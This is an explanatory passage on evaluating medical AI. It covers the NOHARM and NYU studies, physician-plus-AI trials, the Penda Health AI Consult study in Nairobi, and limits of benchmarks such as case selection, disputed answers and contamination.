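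Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the paper. The company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. Two outside experts found the doctors' questions the most convincing part of the study, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought the ratings would favor models that write more fluently. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

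On NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of real requests for specialist advice, the four clinical tools tested also did better as a group than four of the best general models. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different questions and scored different things. Physicians in the NYU study rated whole answers, partly for clarity, while NOHARM checks which actions a system recommends and which it leaves out. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A multiple-choice question can't reveal omissions, because the right action is already on the list. That may be one reason why safety scores on an earlier version of NOHARM correlated only moderately with scores on medical knowledge benchmarks, as *Toward a test of medical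 AI superintelligence* (2026) reports.

### Doctors working with AI

Doctors who use a good model don't necessarily make good decisions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a randomized study of 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The physicians did better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions, and those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Physicians would lose some of the benefit of a better model in the same way.

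These trials used written cases, but a study in Nairobi tested AI during real visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, where about half the clinicians had access to a tool called AI Consult. The tool checks the medical record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, while a red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

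Independent physicians reviewed the visit records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

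This result is encouraging, but the reviewers judged what clinicians had written down, and the tool prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Most of the researchers were also from Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that some outcomes are easy to attribute to the AI, while others, such as deaths, matter more but have many other causes. Errors in the Nairobi records are closely tied to the tool's advice, but patients' recovery is much less so. Even if the half-point difference in recovery were real, a study would need about 24,000 follow-up calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

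The study also can't show whether exam scores predict clinical performance, because it tested only one model. To find out, researchers would have to assign models with different exam scores to comparable clinics, and the difference between two good models would probably be smaller than the difference between GPT-4o and no AI. The tool's usefulness may be limited by something other than exam performance, such as speed. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, since it is awkward for clinicians to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

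### Do the old problems come back?

Clinical tests don't escape the problems of exam questions, and some make them worse.

The benchmarks still vary in difficulty. Fifteen of MedHELM's 22 subcategories contain a single benchmark, so one unusually easy or hard test can determine the result for a whole subcategory. Win rates avoid comparing scores on different scales, but they depend on which other models are included, and adding a weak model would raise most of the others' win rates. In NOHARM, every model did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

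Disputed answers may be more common in tests of clinical work than in exams. Alaa and colleagues treated the decision in a doctor's note as correct, although another doctor might have decided differently. MedHELM's AI jury agreed only moderately with clinicians, though slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

A set of real cases can be as selective as a set of invented ones. NOHARM contains only cases that a doctor wanted to ask a specialist about, all from one medical center. The NYU questions came from clinicians who had chosen to consult a chatbot. The Nairobi study covered ordinary visits, but clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. The same tool might help a specialist much less.

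These tests can handle contamination better. Wu and colleagues published some of NOHARM's cases and kept the rest private. Systems' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95. The researchers then made two models memorize the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. No other system showed this pattern. MedQA has no private questions, so nobody can run the same check on a model that scores 100%.
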